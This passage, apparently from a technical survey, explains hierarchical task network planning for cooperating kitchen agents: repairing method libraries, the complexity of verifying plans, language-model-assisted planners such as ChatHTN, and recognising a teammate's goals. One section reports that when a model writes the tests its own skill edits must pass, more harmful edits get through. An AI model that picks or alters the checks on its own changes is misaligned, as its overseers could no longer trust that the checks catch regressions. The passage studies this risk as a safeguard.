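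A more general repair would let a cook reserve a piece of bread, much as the first step of SHOP2's truck method reserves a truck. The check would then count only unreserved bread, which works for any number of cooks and wastes no trips. But this repair needs a new fact in the state, changes to several rules, and a way for cooks to see each other's reservations. The one-character edit is smaller and easier to read because it handles only the case that appeared in the log.

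### Why an edit might stay local

Changing a method should have only local effects, because a planner such as SHOP considers only the methods for the task it is currently decomposing. If a planning problem never leads to the task "make lettuce burger", no change to that task's methods can affect the plan. A program can follow the hierarchy upwards from an edited method to find every task the edit could affect. An ordinary neural policy has no such guarantee, because the same weights contribute to every action.

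However, the guarantee covers only plans that never reach the edited task, so it tends to cover fewer plans when that task is higher in the hierarchy. Every plan in the burger kitchen passes through "fill orders", so an edit there can change any of them. In experiments by Xu and Muñoz-Avila, removing a method also did the most harm when it was at the top. An edit to shared code can affect several methods too. The three burger methods share a bread check, so changing one number in it altered all three.

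Methods also interact through the state of the world. Suppose a library has only a plain method for beef burgers, and someone adds one above it that garnishes the burger with lettuce. If there is one lettuce and the orders are for a beef burger and then a lettuce burger, SHOP can still fill both by backtracking to the plain method. An agent that plans one order at a time uses the lettuce on the beef burger and can no longer make the lettuce burger, even though the method for lettuce burgers has not changed.

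A change to the library can also break coordination between teammates. During CoWork-X's repairs, the model sometimes gave each burger an owner, a plausible way to avoid conflicts. The code was valid, but ownership prevented efficient hand-offs and lowered the score. An edit changes both cooks at once if they run the same file, but if only one does, the other may still rely on the old behaviour.

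A model that repairs errors reported in logs will also tend to add preconditions and seldom remove them. A precondition that is too loose leads to a failed action, which the log records with its location. One that is too strict causes a wasted trip or a missed opportunity, but no error. CoWork-X partly corrects for this by reporting long idle periods and the mix of actions, but a cook fetching unneeded bread would not be counted as idle.

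*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for both kinds of mistake. Each skill includes explicit conditions and expected behaviour, which the system uses to judge a run before comparing that judgement with the actual outcome. If a failed run meets the skill's criteria, they may be too loose, and if a successful run doesn't, they may be too strict. Ma and colleagues accept a revision only if its judgements of stored runs agree with the outcomes at least as well as the old version's, by three measures. With this and other features, the agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and on 85.9% in a simulated online shop.

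### How often edits break something

Evidence suggests that agents often lose old abilities when they update themselves. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found such losses whether agents updated their weights, workflows, written skills or memory. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote a workflow to handle difficult airline, retail and telecom tasks. The resulting workflow solved 41.8% of simple tasks and 23.9% of difficult ones. When the rewrites had to respect the original workflow's goals and constraints, the figures were 52.8% and 33.4%.

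The unprotected workflow had accumulated extra checks. Each was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they rejected valid actions that were slightly unusual. The bread rule carries the same risk on a small scale. Yu and colleagues also observed forgetting that came from a limit on the number of stored skills, so number theory skills displaced geometry skills. A library of methods does not need such a limit.

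Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, measured the effect of checking each skill edit against stored tests before accepting it, across four systems that revise skills and three sets of tasks. Without the tests, accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 13.9 percentage points as the skills changed. With them, it fell by 5.0 points, but accuracy on new tasks was about one point lower.

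Their system turns each skill's past runs into about eight tests. Some check the answer, some check that a necessary step happened, and some check that a known mistake did not recur. An edit that passes every test enters the library. The system discards an edit that fails badly and sends one that fails mildly back to the model for up to three repair attempts. Checking the steps matters because a faulty edit can still give the right answer most of the time. In an example from Yi and colleagues, an edit improves how a skill ranks search results but drops the step that removes duplicates, so the fault appears only when the results contain duplicates.

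The model must not be able to choose the tests that its own edit has to pass. When the tests stayed fixed during repair, 9% of the repaired versions that passed still damaged old behaviour. When the system wrote new tests in response to the edit, 24% did.

People are poor judges of edits they only read. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge edits from an audit in which half were harmful. Seeing only the changed text, the students were right 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing. With the tests and their results, they were right 84.6% of the time, and their median time per edit fell from 95 to 61 seconds. So even if a library is readable enough for people to understand an edit, they may still not see what it breaks. The people who edited a partner's decision tree in Paleja and colleagues' study could play another round to see what had happened.

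Tests catch more breakages when skills change one at a time. The share caught fell from 71% to 52% when an edit changed five skills at once, because skills can each pass their own tests but fail in combination. Tests also protect only the behaviour they cover. After an accepted edit, old tasks that the tests covered got worse 4.0% of the time, and uncovered ones 18% of the time.

These skills were mostly text and code for a language model to use, so the exact rates may not carry over to HTNs. The remedy should work even better for HTNs, because a planner can run a stored kitchen problem in a fraction of a second and gives the same plan every time. Keeping "one lettuce, two orders, both must be served" as a permanent test would catch the garnished-burger fault before the changed library was used. Showing that every other problem still works would take a proof.

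### Finding which rule to correct

In the bread example, the log showed which step was faulty, but often the author knows only that a sensible plan is not legal under the rules. In *Change the World* (2021), Lin and Bercher studied this case for HTNs with totally ordered tasks, where the problem is to change the methods in a flawed library so that one given plan becomes legal. They showed that this problem is NP-complete, so someone can efficiently check a proposed correction, given the right evidence, but every known algorithm for finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. (This is a different Lin from the one behind CoWork-X.)

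The two researchers extended the result to partially ordered tasks and several wanted plans in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (2023). The permitted changes were adding a step to a method, removing a step, and removing a constraint on the order of steps. The difficulty has three separate causes:

1. Nobody has specified which methods should produce the plan.
2. Even when the methods are known, it can be unclear which step in them corresponds to which step in the plan. If the methods call for chopping three times, in a partly fixed order, each "chop" in the plan could be any of the three.
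3. If the plan contains a step that the methods lack, that step could belong in any of several methods.

The first cause alone makes the problem hard, even if the only permitted change is to remove ordering constraints. Removing all of them can only make more plans legal, but deciding whether the methods can then produce the plan is itself NP-hard.

If the author answers the first two questions, removing steps and ordering constraints takes polynomial time. Adding a step remains hard because of the third question. This suggests that authors can use the hierarchy to make repairs much easier by marking which method should produce each part of a wanted plan, at least when no steps need to be added.

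Authors often also want to forbid certain plans, such as one that sends out raw beef. This makes the problem at least as hard as before and possibly harder. A program can show that a wanted plan is legal by finding one way to produce it, but to show that a forbidden plan is illegal, it must rule out every way. Lin and Bercher place this version between NP and the larger class $\Sigma_2^p$, but do not settle exactly where.

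These are worst-case results, and language models find many practical corrections quickly. Lutalo and Bercher (2026), in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, tested this on 156 libraries from which earlier researchers had randomly deleted steps. Their program treats the library as a grammar and the desired plan as a sentence, and discards rules that cannot contribute to that sentence. A language model then proposes steps to add, and a standard parsing algorithm checks whether the repaired grammar produces the plan.

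With OpenAI's o4-mini, the program repaired 145 libraries. An earlier method, which turns the repair into a new planning problem, repaired 57 when it searched for the smallest repair and 76 when it accepted larger ones. The size of the smallest repair was known for 57 libraries, and o4-mini matched it in 42 of them. Most of its failures were on longer plans, especially those over about 40 steps. The model was given no task names, because the researchers had replaced each one with a number or a code. A current model given names such as "turn on stove" would have more information to use.

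The parser guarantees that the repaired library allows the wanted plan, but not that the correction is the one the author intended. Suppose neither beef-burger method turns on the stove, and the author supplies a single correct plan, for a plain burger. The smallest correction adds the missing step to the plain method only. The parser accepts this repair because the wanted plan is now legal, but the garnished method still never turns on the stove. The author could reveal the error by also supplying a correct plan for a garnished burger, or by making the cooking operator require that the stove be on, which both methods would then have to satisfy.

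## What can be proved about a task network

When a parser accepts a repaired library, it has proved that the rules now allow one particular plan. That is a narrow guarantee, and people who call task rules "verifiable" often want more. They may have any of four questions in mind:

- Is this sequence of steps a legal way to do the task?
- Do the rules allow any plan at all from this starting state?
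- Does every plan that the rules allow achieve what the task is supposed to achieve?
- Can a plan pass through an unsafe state?

For a small kitchen, a program can answer all four questions quickly. For larger libraries, the computation needed differs enormously between questions, and no program can determine, for every library, whether a plan exists.

### Checking one plan

Without a hierarchy, a plan is easy to check by going through the steps, testing each precondition, and seeing whether the goal holds at the end. For an HTN plan, one must also check that the methods can produce it from the initial tasks. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification and Its Implications for Plan Recognition* that this check is NP-complete, even for a sequence of steps that runs without error.

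If the methods put all their subtasks in a fixed order, the check takes only polynomial time, because a program can parse the plan as it would parse a sentence. Lin, Behnke and colleagues, in *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, adapted a standard parsing algorithm called CYK to do this. (This is the Lin who studied library repair with Bercher, not the one behind CoWork-X.) The algorithm works as follows:

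1. Run the plan and record the state before each step.
2. Split every method with more than two subtasks into a chain of pairs. The plain beef method becomes "cook, then finish beef burger", where the helper task "finish beef burger" consists of stack-beef and serve.
3. Take each unbroken stretch of the plan, shorter ones before the longer ones that contain them, and try every way of cutting it in two. If a method's two subtasks match the two parts, and its precondition holds in the state before the stretch, record the method's task for that stretch.
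4. Accept the plan if the record for the whole plan includes the initial task.

An extra step deals with methods that have one subtask or none. For the six-step kitchen plan (cook, stack-beef, serve, chop, stack-lettuce, serve), the algorithm finds these tasks:

| Steps | The two parts | Task | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | stack-beef, serve | finish beef burger | none |
| 5–6 | stack-lettuce, serve | finish lettuce burger | none |
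| 1–3 | cook, finish beef burger | make beef burger | raw beef before step 1 |
| 4–6 | chop, finish lettuce burger | make lettuce burger | lettuce before step 4 |
| 1–6 | make beef burger, make lettuce burger | fill orders | none |

The last row shows that the plan is legal. If the cook made the lettuce burger first, the parser would still find both burger tasks but would reject the plan, because no method joins them in that order.

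A plan with $n$ steps has $(n^3-n)/6$ possible cuts, which is 35 for six steps and 166,650 for a hundred. The number of methods can matter more than the length of the plan, since some problems have over 10,000 methods while plans normally have fewer than a thousand steps. Lin and colleagues therefore look up methods by their subtasks instead of going through the whole list.

Those counts are so high partly because verifiers usually replace variables with concrete objects first. With ten objects, a method with five variables can turn into 100,000 methods. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) analyzes the complexity of checking a plan against methods that still contain variables. Even with a fixed order of subtasks, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. If every method also has at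 least one subtask, it is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier but still very hard in the worst case. The proof uses compound tasks with enough arguments to serve as a computer's memory. Kitchen methods have one or two variables, so this worst case is a concern for unusual libraries.

### When tasks overlap

Parsing works because each task takes up an unbroken stretch of the plan, which is no longer true when two cooks' steps interleave. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, proved that verification is then NP-complete even if every task is a primitive step, there are only two kinds of action, neither has preconditions or effects, and each agent follows a fixed list.

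The hard part is working out who did what. Suppose Ann's list is "chop, serve", Ben's is "chop, chop", and the log is "chop, serve, chop, chop". If the verifier credits the first chop to Ben, nobody is ready to serve, so it has to go back and credit Ann instead. The number of such choices grows with more cooks and longer lists.

For a small team the check takes little computation, because the verifier only has to track how far each cook may have got. With ten steps per cook, two cooks give 11² = 121 combinations, four give 14,641 and eight give about 214 million. Brand and colleagues prove more generally that the check takes polynomial time as long as the number of tasks that can overlap stays below a fixed limit, not counting tasks with no ordering constraints at all. That time rises steeply as the limit increases. In this simple case, the log could also record which cook took each action,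 so the verifier could check each cook's actions separately.

Verifiers can also give different results for the same plan when tasks overlap. Oates notes that verifiers based on parsing apply method preconditions as SHOP2 does, while those that translate the check into another kind of problem apply HDDL's looser rule. The plan that ships an order through a closed loading bay would fail the first kind and pass the second. Theorists have often left method preconditions out of their definitions because HDDL's translation removes them, so their results did not automatically apply to SHOP2's reading. Oates's translation makes many of those results apply, because it keeps a library within the restricted classes for which researchers have worked out how hard planning is.

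### Correcting a plan that fails the check

A verifier can return the decomposition tree as a proof when it accepts a plan, but it usually gives no further information when it rejects one. In a talk at the 2025 ICAPS workshop on hierarchical planning, Roman Barták argued that verifiers should suggest corrections instead. In *Correcting Hierarchical Plans by Action Deletion* (2021), Barták, Ondrčková and colleagues find the smallest number of actions whose removal makes the plan legal. Later versions of the method can also insert actions.

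If the cook needlessly chops a spare lettuce, deleting that step corrects the plan. If she finishes the lettuce burger but never serves it, deleting steps cannot correct the plan, but inserting "serve" can. These corrections also explain what was wrong with the plan.

However, they assume that the library is correct. If the cook serves the lettuce burger first, the smallest correction deletes three steps and inserts three, but it may be better to remove an arbitrary ordering rule from "fill orders". Choosing between these fixes requires someone who knows whether the order matters.

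### Whether any plan exists

No program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether it has a plan. The standard proof uses the similarity between methods and grammars. Suppose two cooks each have a recursive task, and their steps can interleave. Each cook's methods generate the sentences of one grammar, with actions as words. Suppose also that the operators' preconditions are set so that each step by the first cook allows only the matching step by the second. Then a complete plan exists only if the two grammars have a sentence in common, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars. The problem is therefore undecidable even with just two agents who have to match each other step by step.

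Restrictions on the library make it decidable again. Zhang and Bercher, in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (2025), list the main ones:

| Restriction | Cost of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most one compound task in each task network, always last | PSPACE-complete, the same as planning without a hierarchy |
| Every task network puts its tasks in a fixed order | EXPTIME-complete |
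| No task can reappear inside its own breakdown | NEXPTIME-complete |
| A task can reappear inside its own breakdown only as the last subtask | EXPSPACE-complete |
| At most one compound task in each task network, in any position | Ackermann-complete |

An Ackermann-complete problem is decidable only in principle, because its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials. The other entries also allow at least exponential running times in the worst case, but many practical libraries are far easier. The burger library has a fixed order and no recursion, and the plate-carrying methods are recursive but also have a fixed order. The search-and-rescue methods that Xu and Muñoz-Avila used scan a place, rescue the people there and call the same task again for the rest of the area, so they fit the restriction on last subtasks.

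A time limit also makes it easier to decide whether a plan exists. Burger games have a fixed length, so a plan with more steps than the game has timesteps is useless. Lauer and colleagues note that once the variables have been replaced by objects, deciding whether a plan of limited length exists is NP-complete, about as hard as verifying a plan.

Another option is to let the planner add actions that no method calls for. Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, proved that this makes the problem decidable. Pantůčková and Barták (2025), in *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, built a planner that uses this idea. Their planner finds the shortest sequence of steps that the methods allow, ignoring preconditions, and then uses an ordinary planner to add the missing actions. In their example, the method for delivering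 a package has only two steps, loading it at one place and unloading it at another. The truck starts somewhere else, so the planner inserts the drive to the first place and the drive from there to the second.

Letting the planner insert actions makes an incomplete library much more useful, but the methods then no longer limit what the agent may do. Pantůčková and Barták let whoever writes the library list the actions the planner may insert. For a kitchen, the list might include "fetch bread" but not "turn off the stove".

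### Whether a task does what its name promises

A plan can follow a task network's rules and still fail to achieve what the network's author wanted. Once people have annotated the compound tasks with their intended effects, a program can search for a legal plan from a given starting state that ends without one of those effects. If no such plan exists, every legal plan from that state achieves all of them. This check can be done in advance, but it can take as much computation as deciding whether a plan exists.

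The alternative is to check each plan as the planner builds it. ChatHTN (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025), which Xu and Muñoz-Avila later extended to learn methods, does this. It plans as SHOP does, but prompts a language model to break down a compound task when no method applies or when all applicable methods lead to dead ends. A second prompt has the model convert its answer into a list containing only operators and their arguments. Because the model's answers may be wrong, ChatHTN puts a verifier task after the subtasks of every breakdown, whether it came from a method or the model. If a step or the verifier fails, the planner returns to an earlier choice.

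A verifier task is a primitive task whose preconditions are the declared effects of a compound task. It changes nothing, so its only function is to stop the planner from continuing when those effects do not hold.

Suppose the library has no method for the lettuce burger, and bread 1 is already part of the beef burger. If the model outputs "chop, stack-lettuce on bread 1, serve", the second step fails because bread 1 is gone. If it outputs "chop, stack-lettuce on bread 2" and omits the serve step, both steps run, but the verifier detects that the order has not been served. The planner rejects both answers regardless of how the model produced them.

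Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on one representative problem in each of three domains: package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue. With its full method library, ChatHTN found a plan for each problem without calling GPT-4-turbo. They then removed single methods, or all the methods for one task, and gave the planner up to five tries. It found a plan every time, usually on the first try, though package delivery without one of its top-level methods took five. When they made the problems unsolvable, GPT-4-turbo still proposed steps, but ChatHTN rejected them all. A newer model would need fewer tries, but the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model's answers.

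The guarantee is called soundness. Every plan that ChatHTN returns can run from start to finish, and each compound task's promised effects hold when its last step ends. This leaves several things open:

- **The promise may be too weak.** "The beef order has been served" does not rule out using the last lettuce.
- **A later task may undo the effect.** If the list is "clean the knife, make lettuce burger", the chopping dirties the knife again, and the plan still counts as correct.
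- **The planner may find nothing.** ChatHTN can miss a plan that exists, because the model may answer wrongly on every try. It can also fall into an endless loop, so the software gives up on a branch when the same task comes up again in the same state.

### How correct methods make a wrong plan

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues check every breakdown, including those from carefully hand-written methods, because of a problem that first appeared in HTN-MAKER. Methods that this program learned from a single recorded plan always combined into correct plans, but methods it learned from several recordings sometimes combined into plans that ran without accomplishing the task. The researchers were surprised to see the same problem in ChatHTN when the language model's breakdowns were mixed with hand-written methods that had worked perfectly without them. They do not report how often this happened.

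For example, suppose the task "close the kitchen" must end with the last order served and the knife clean. A program learns a method for it from a cook who cleaned the knife and then made a lettuce burger with lettuce that was already chopped. Later the library gains another method for the lettuce burger, which chops the lettuce first. Each method is correct for the situation it came from, but together they produce a plan that cleans the knife and then leaves it dirty from chopping the lettuce.

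This happens because a method with compound subtasks relies on everything those subtasks leave unchanged, which the promises do not cover. A method made up only of executable steps avoids this problem if the steps run without interruption, because goal regression accounts for every effect of every step. Xu and Muñoz-Avila learn only methods of this kind, so each learned method provably achieves its task whenever its preconditions hold.

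A verifier task after "close the kitchen" would catch the dirty knife during planning, and the planner could then look for another way to break down the task. The check takes little computation because it tests a few facts per compound task. But it covers only one plan at a time, so a faulty combination can stay in a library for months until some order triggers it.

### Whether an unsafe state can occur

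A plan can achieve its guaranteed outcome and still cause danger along the way. Model checkers search the states a system can reach and report a path to any state that breaks a stated rule. Researchers have applied them to planning domains, usually by translating the operators for the checker and letting it try any sequence of actions.

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, showed that checking a planning model without considering the planner's goal produces false alarms. In their example, the operators allow someone to start a microwave oven with the door open, which leads to an error. A checker reports this path, but a planner with the goal of heating food would close the door first, because the food does not get hot otherwise. Designers who respond to such alarms may add restrictions that block useful behaviour.

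One way to check for dangerous plans is to report a path only if it breaks the safety rule and also reaches the goal, and to forbid any actions after the goal. This check has been proved to find a dangerous plan exactly when one exists, provided that the planner never includes unnecessary steps. Each check covers only one starting state and one goal.

That condition excludes many HTN planners, because a method may prescribe steps that the goal does not need, such as washing hands between burgers. Some alarms that look false can also point to real risks. A planner that finishes its plan before acting will never start the oven with the door open, but a language model agent that executes each action as it chooses it might, and a partner might open the door at the wrong moment. For an agent that works with others, it seems better to treat the alarm as real and make a closed door a precondition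 of starting the oven.

To take the methods into account, an author can add an effect to the operators that records whether danger has ever occurred, then look for a legal plan that ends with danger recorded. This is again as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. Brand and colleagues studied a closely related question, whether a given state can be reached when tasks overlap. This question is NP-complete even if each agent follows a fixed list and there are only five actions and four possible states. With a small fixed number of states and no ordering constraints between the tasks, it can be answered in polynomial time.

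### If the model is wrong, or someone else acts

All of these proofs concern the operators as written. If the "cook" operator does not require the stove to be on, a program can prove that a plan serves both orders even when the plan would serve raw beef. This is the main objection to calling task rules verifiable, and it is serious.

Checks against stated promises catch operators that contradict the promises, but not operators that are consistently wrong about the world. The faulty files in the CoWork-X experiments illustrate both cases. The starting file had operators that left the state unchanged. A verifier task would have exposed this immediately, because no plan could make the simulated order count as served. Qwen's file always recorded that there was no fresh beef, so a program could have proved from the file that no plan for a beef burger existed, even though one could be made in the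 kitchen.

A proof about a plan depends on every operator in it predicting its effects correctly, which only observation can check. After each step, an agent can compare the state the operator predicted with the state it observes. If an operator's prediction is right in all of 300 trials, its error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, in situations like those tested. Even so, if each step independently failed 1% of the time, a six-step plan would fail about 6% of the time and a 50-step plan about 40%.

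The other part of the objection matters more for teams. If a partner takes the last bread after the planner has counted on it, a correct proof no longer applies. Oates's lock keeps other tasks in the plan from interfering, but it does not stop a person from taking the bread. The agent can recheck each operator's precondition before acting to detect the failure, but it then needs a new plan. *Hierarchical Plan Repair via Plan Recognition and Plan Correction* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) describes how to change the remaining steps after a sudden change while still respecting the hierarchy.

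A stronger approach includes the interference in the model. Chan, Roberts and Nau's ICAPS workshop paper allows each action to have several possible outcomes. It calls a policy safe if success remains possible from every situation the policy can lead to. Stacking a burger might have two outcomes, a finished burger or missing bread. The policy is safe if the cook can always fetch more bread, and unsafe if the supply can run out. But the approach covers only the kinds of interference that the modeler anticipated, and a human partner's choices are not random outcomes with known probabilities.

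Despite this objection, the proofs have value, but they show only that the plan will work if the operators are right and nobody interferes in ways the model leaves out. When the plan fails, the agent can find out which condition failed by checking the state after each step.

### What can be proved about a neural policy

Programs can prove things about neural networks too. The usual method considers a whole region of inputs at once and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a tiny network decides whether to garnish a beef burger by calculating

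$$g = 2\max(0,\, l - w) - 1$$

where $l$ is the number of lettuces and $w$ the number of lettuce burgers on order. It garnishes if $g$ is positive. Take all inputs with at most one lettuce and one or two orders. Then $l - w$ lies between −2 and 0, so the maximum is 0 and $g$ is −1. The network therefore never uses the last lettuce while someone is waiting for it, and the proof covers the whole region.

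With up to two lettuces, the same calculation gives a range from −1 to 1, which is inconclusive, so the program has to split the region into smaller pieces. In large networks the ranges become looser at every layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from such maximum functions, but they still verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Later tools handle much larger networks by combining calculated ranges with splitting.

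A proof of this kind needs no model of the world, because it concerns only what the network chooses in given situations, not the consequences. This is an advantage over task rules. But proving that both customers get their food requires following the network's choices through a whole game, and that takes a model of the kitchen and the partner. The objection about wrong models then applies equally to networks.

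Another approach replaces the network with something easier to check. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. As the tree plays, each situation it reaches is labeled with the action the network would take. The next tree learns from these examples, with more weight on situations where a mistake does more harm. The researchers extracted a tree that provably never loses a toy version of the game *Pong*. The proof covers only the tree, so the agent has to run the tree instead of the network to benefit from it.

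Extracting each agent's tree separately is risky for teams, because small deviations in one agent can disrupt another. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees together, so that each accounts for the other agents' predicted actions. In three simple simulated environments, the resulting agents coordinated better than agents with separately extracted trees. However, as with the *Overcooked* trees that Paleja and colleagues trained, making a policy checkable can reduce its performance.

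The level of detail also affects which kind of policy allows the more useful proof. The CoWork-X library has no positions, so one cannot state or prove in its terms that the cooks never block each other. If a network chooses every move from the positions of both cooks, one could prove that it never steps into a square next to its partner in a given set of positions. However, proving that the two cooks always get past each other would again require a model of what the partner does.

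## How agents coordinate with a shared task hierarchy and without one

Agents working as a team have to predict each other's actions, as when two cooks meet in a corridor. They also have to decide who does which task, in what order, and how to share things that only one of them can use at a time, such as a counter square or the last piece of bread. These problems arise whether the agents follow written task rules or trained networks. A task hierarchy can specify how to solve them in symbols before the agents act, whereas with a flat policy the solutions emerge during training and exist only as tendencies to choose some actions over others.

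### One hand-off in four parts

In Forced Coordination, an *Overcooked* kitchen, a row of counters separates the two cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone. Ann, on the left, can reach the onions and the dishes. Ben, on the right, can reach the pots and the serving counter. Everything Ann fetches has to cross one of the three counter squares they share. A soup takes 17 interactions. Ann uses eight to pick up three onions and a dish and put each on the counter. Ben uses nine to pick up all four, put the onions in the pot, fill the dish and serve it.

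A library for this kitchen could have a compound task "pass", with variables for the giver, the receiver, the item and the square. Its method has three steps:

| Step | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| take (giver, item) | giver can reach the item | giver holds the item |
| put (giver, item, square) | giver holds the item, square is free | item is on the square, square is taken |
| pick (receiver, item, square) | item is on the square | receiver holds the item, square is free |

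The planner decides who does what by filling in the variables. If it tries Ben as the giver, "take" fails because he cannot reach the onions, so the giver must be Ann. The order follows from the facts each step needs. For example, "pick" comes after "put" because it requires the item to be on the square. The free-square condition controls how the cooks share the counter. If only one square is usable, Ann must wait for Ben to clear it before her second, third and fourth items. With three squares, she waits only once, before the fourth. Each cook's steps can be predicted from the plan because it contains the steps of both.

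### One planner for the whole team

Lallement, de Silva and Alami (2014) describe HATP, a planner for robots and people. It plans as SHOP does, but for all the agents at once, and the first variable of every operator is the agent who will carry it out. After finding a complete sequence of steps, it splits the sequence into one stream per agent and adds a link wherever one agent's step supplies something that another agent's step needs.

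In one dockyard example, a robot carries two containers from one place to another, with a crane at each end. The plan has 11 steps, four for each crane and three for the robot. The first crane can lift the second container while the robot delivers the first, but cannot load it until the robot returns. For a step that needs two agents at once, such as handing an object directly to a person, the operator lists both agents, and they must start together.

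A correct team plan can still be a bad one to take part in, so HATP lets users add "social rules" that reject plans in which someone waits too long, one agent does an unfair share of the effort, or the agents depend on each other at too many points. The last rule matters because one late step can delay everyone who depends on it. For the soup, this rule would favour the plan with three counter squares, which has five links between the cooks, over the plan with one square, which has seven.

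These benefits require a lot of search. HATP applies the social rules only after it has generated the plans, and it handles unordered subtasks by trying every order, so a method with six unordered subtasks becomes 720 alternatives. The robot tells its human partner which steps are hers and watches whether she does them, but she may not follow the plan.

### Separate planners with shared rules

A single planner needs everyone's abilities and observations in one place. Agents can avoid this by each running a copy of the same planner. If both copies start from the same state and search in the same order, they find the same joint plan, and each agent carries out its own part without any messages. The plans can differ if the agents observe different things. If Ann knows that the top square is free and Ben does not, her copy may plan to use it while his plans to use the middle one. The rules also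 have to name the agents. The two CoWork-X cooks share a file that doesn't name them, so both could count on the same piece of bread.

Cardoso and Bordini (2017), in *A Multi-Agent Extension of a Hierarchical Task Network Planning Formalism*, give each agent its own rules and planner, so no agent has to reveal all its abilities. They extend each SHOP2 operator with a list of other agents' actions that would conflict with it and a list of those it depends on. If Ben picks up an object that Ann has put down, his "pick" would list her "put" as a dependency. The developer has to write these lists by hand, and the translator that builds the planning files cannot detect a missing entry. For two agents with six operators each, the developer has to consider 36 pairs of actions between agents, and for four such agents, 216.

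In *Decentralised Planning for Multi-Agent Programming Platforms* (2019), by the same two researchers, agents first allocate goals among themselves, then each makes an HTN plan for its own goals, and they coordinate during execution to deal with clashes. Across three test systems, this approach planned and executed faster than four other multi-agent planners. It should suit teams whose goals are mostly independent. It would help Ann and Ben less, because neither can achieve anything alone.

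Video games have used a chain of command to coordinate bots. In *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter* (2007), a master's thesis supervised partly at the studio Guerrilla, Verweij proposed one commander for each side, who directs several group leaders, who in turn direct individual bots. Guerrilla describes this research as the basis for the multiplayer bots in *Killzone 2*. The bots have some freedom in how they carry out orders. In an example from GameSpot's *The Future of AI in Games*, an engineer ordered to defend an area builds a gun turret, then patrols.

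A chain of command is a hierarchy of agents, not of tasks, but the two can be combined because each rank can use methods to break its orders into smaller tasks. Verweij's *HTN Planning in Decima* presents the HTN planner that makes high-level decisions for computer-controlled characters in Guerrilla's game engine.

### Working out a teammate's plan

An agent has to infer a human partner's plan from her actions, because she does not run a planner. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) explains that the parsing used to verify complete plans can also help infer a plan from actions. But the agent has seen only her first few actions, so it must also work out how her plan might continue. Pantůčková, Ondrčková and Barták apply parsing to unfinished action sequences in *Parsing-Based Recognition of Hierarchical Plans Using the Grammar Constraint*.

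Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2018), in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, turn the problem into one that an ordinary HTN planner can solve:

1. Add a new top-level task with one method for each goal the person might have.
2. Make a special copy of each observed action, which can run only after the copy of the action before it.
3. Add a last step that can run only after all the copies have.
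4. Ask the planner for a plan.

Any plan the planner finds must include the observed actions in the right order, and the method it chose for the new task shows the person's likely goal. The test used a kitchen with five starters, 30 main dishes and five desserts, which make over 1,000 possible meals. The planner found an answer in 99% of cases, typically within 3.7 seconds. With a fifth of the actions hidden, it found one in 85%. Answers within a few seconds are fast enough for a robot helping with dinner, but too slow for a game like *Overcooked*.

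The method gives one guess at the goal without estimating how likely it is, and it rules out a goal completely if a single action does not fit. For example, if someone making soup stops to pick up a plate, and the library's soup methods have no such step, the planner rules out soup. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how likely each goal is. Its model assumes that a person picks methods at random, with those that take less effort more likely, then picks at random among the steps that are ready. It also assumes that the observer may be watching at any point in the plan.

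Suppose a cook has just chopped a lettuce. She is making either only a lettuce burger, which takes three steps, or also a plain beef burger, which brings the total to six steps in two independent chains. Both goals are equally likely at the start. If she is making only the lettuce burger, she has to chop first, and the chance that she has done exactly one step is 1/4, since zero, one, two and three steps are equally likely. If she is making both, the chance that she has done exactly one step is 1/7, and the chance that this step was chopping lettuce rather than cooking beef is 1/2, which gives 1/14. The chance that she is making only the lettuce burger is therefore 1/4 divided by the sum of 1/4 and 1/14, or about 78%. If she then starts cooking beef, it falls to zero.

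Real libraries have far too many plans to add up like this, so Zhang and colleagues compare the planner's best plan that fits the observations with its best plan overall, and do so for no more than five candidate goals. The table shows how often each system identified the right meal in the large kitchen, when it saw every action up to that point:

| Share of the plan seen | Höller and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, first choice | Zhang and colleagues, among first three |
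|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

Probabilities help early on, when help is most valuable, but from 60% onwards the top guess is worse than the older system's. The list of three guesses is probably more useful to a teammate than the top guess alone. If all three meals need onions, the teammate can fetch onions without knowing which meal it is.

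Both tests are easier than recognising what real cooks are doing, because a planner generated the meals from the same rules that the recognisers used, and real cooks don't always follow those rules. Zhang and colleagues extend their model to allow actions that no method includes, at a lower probability. This requires a planner that can insert extra actions, and such planners still have restrictions.

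### Commitments

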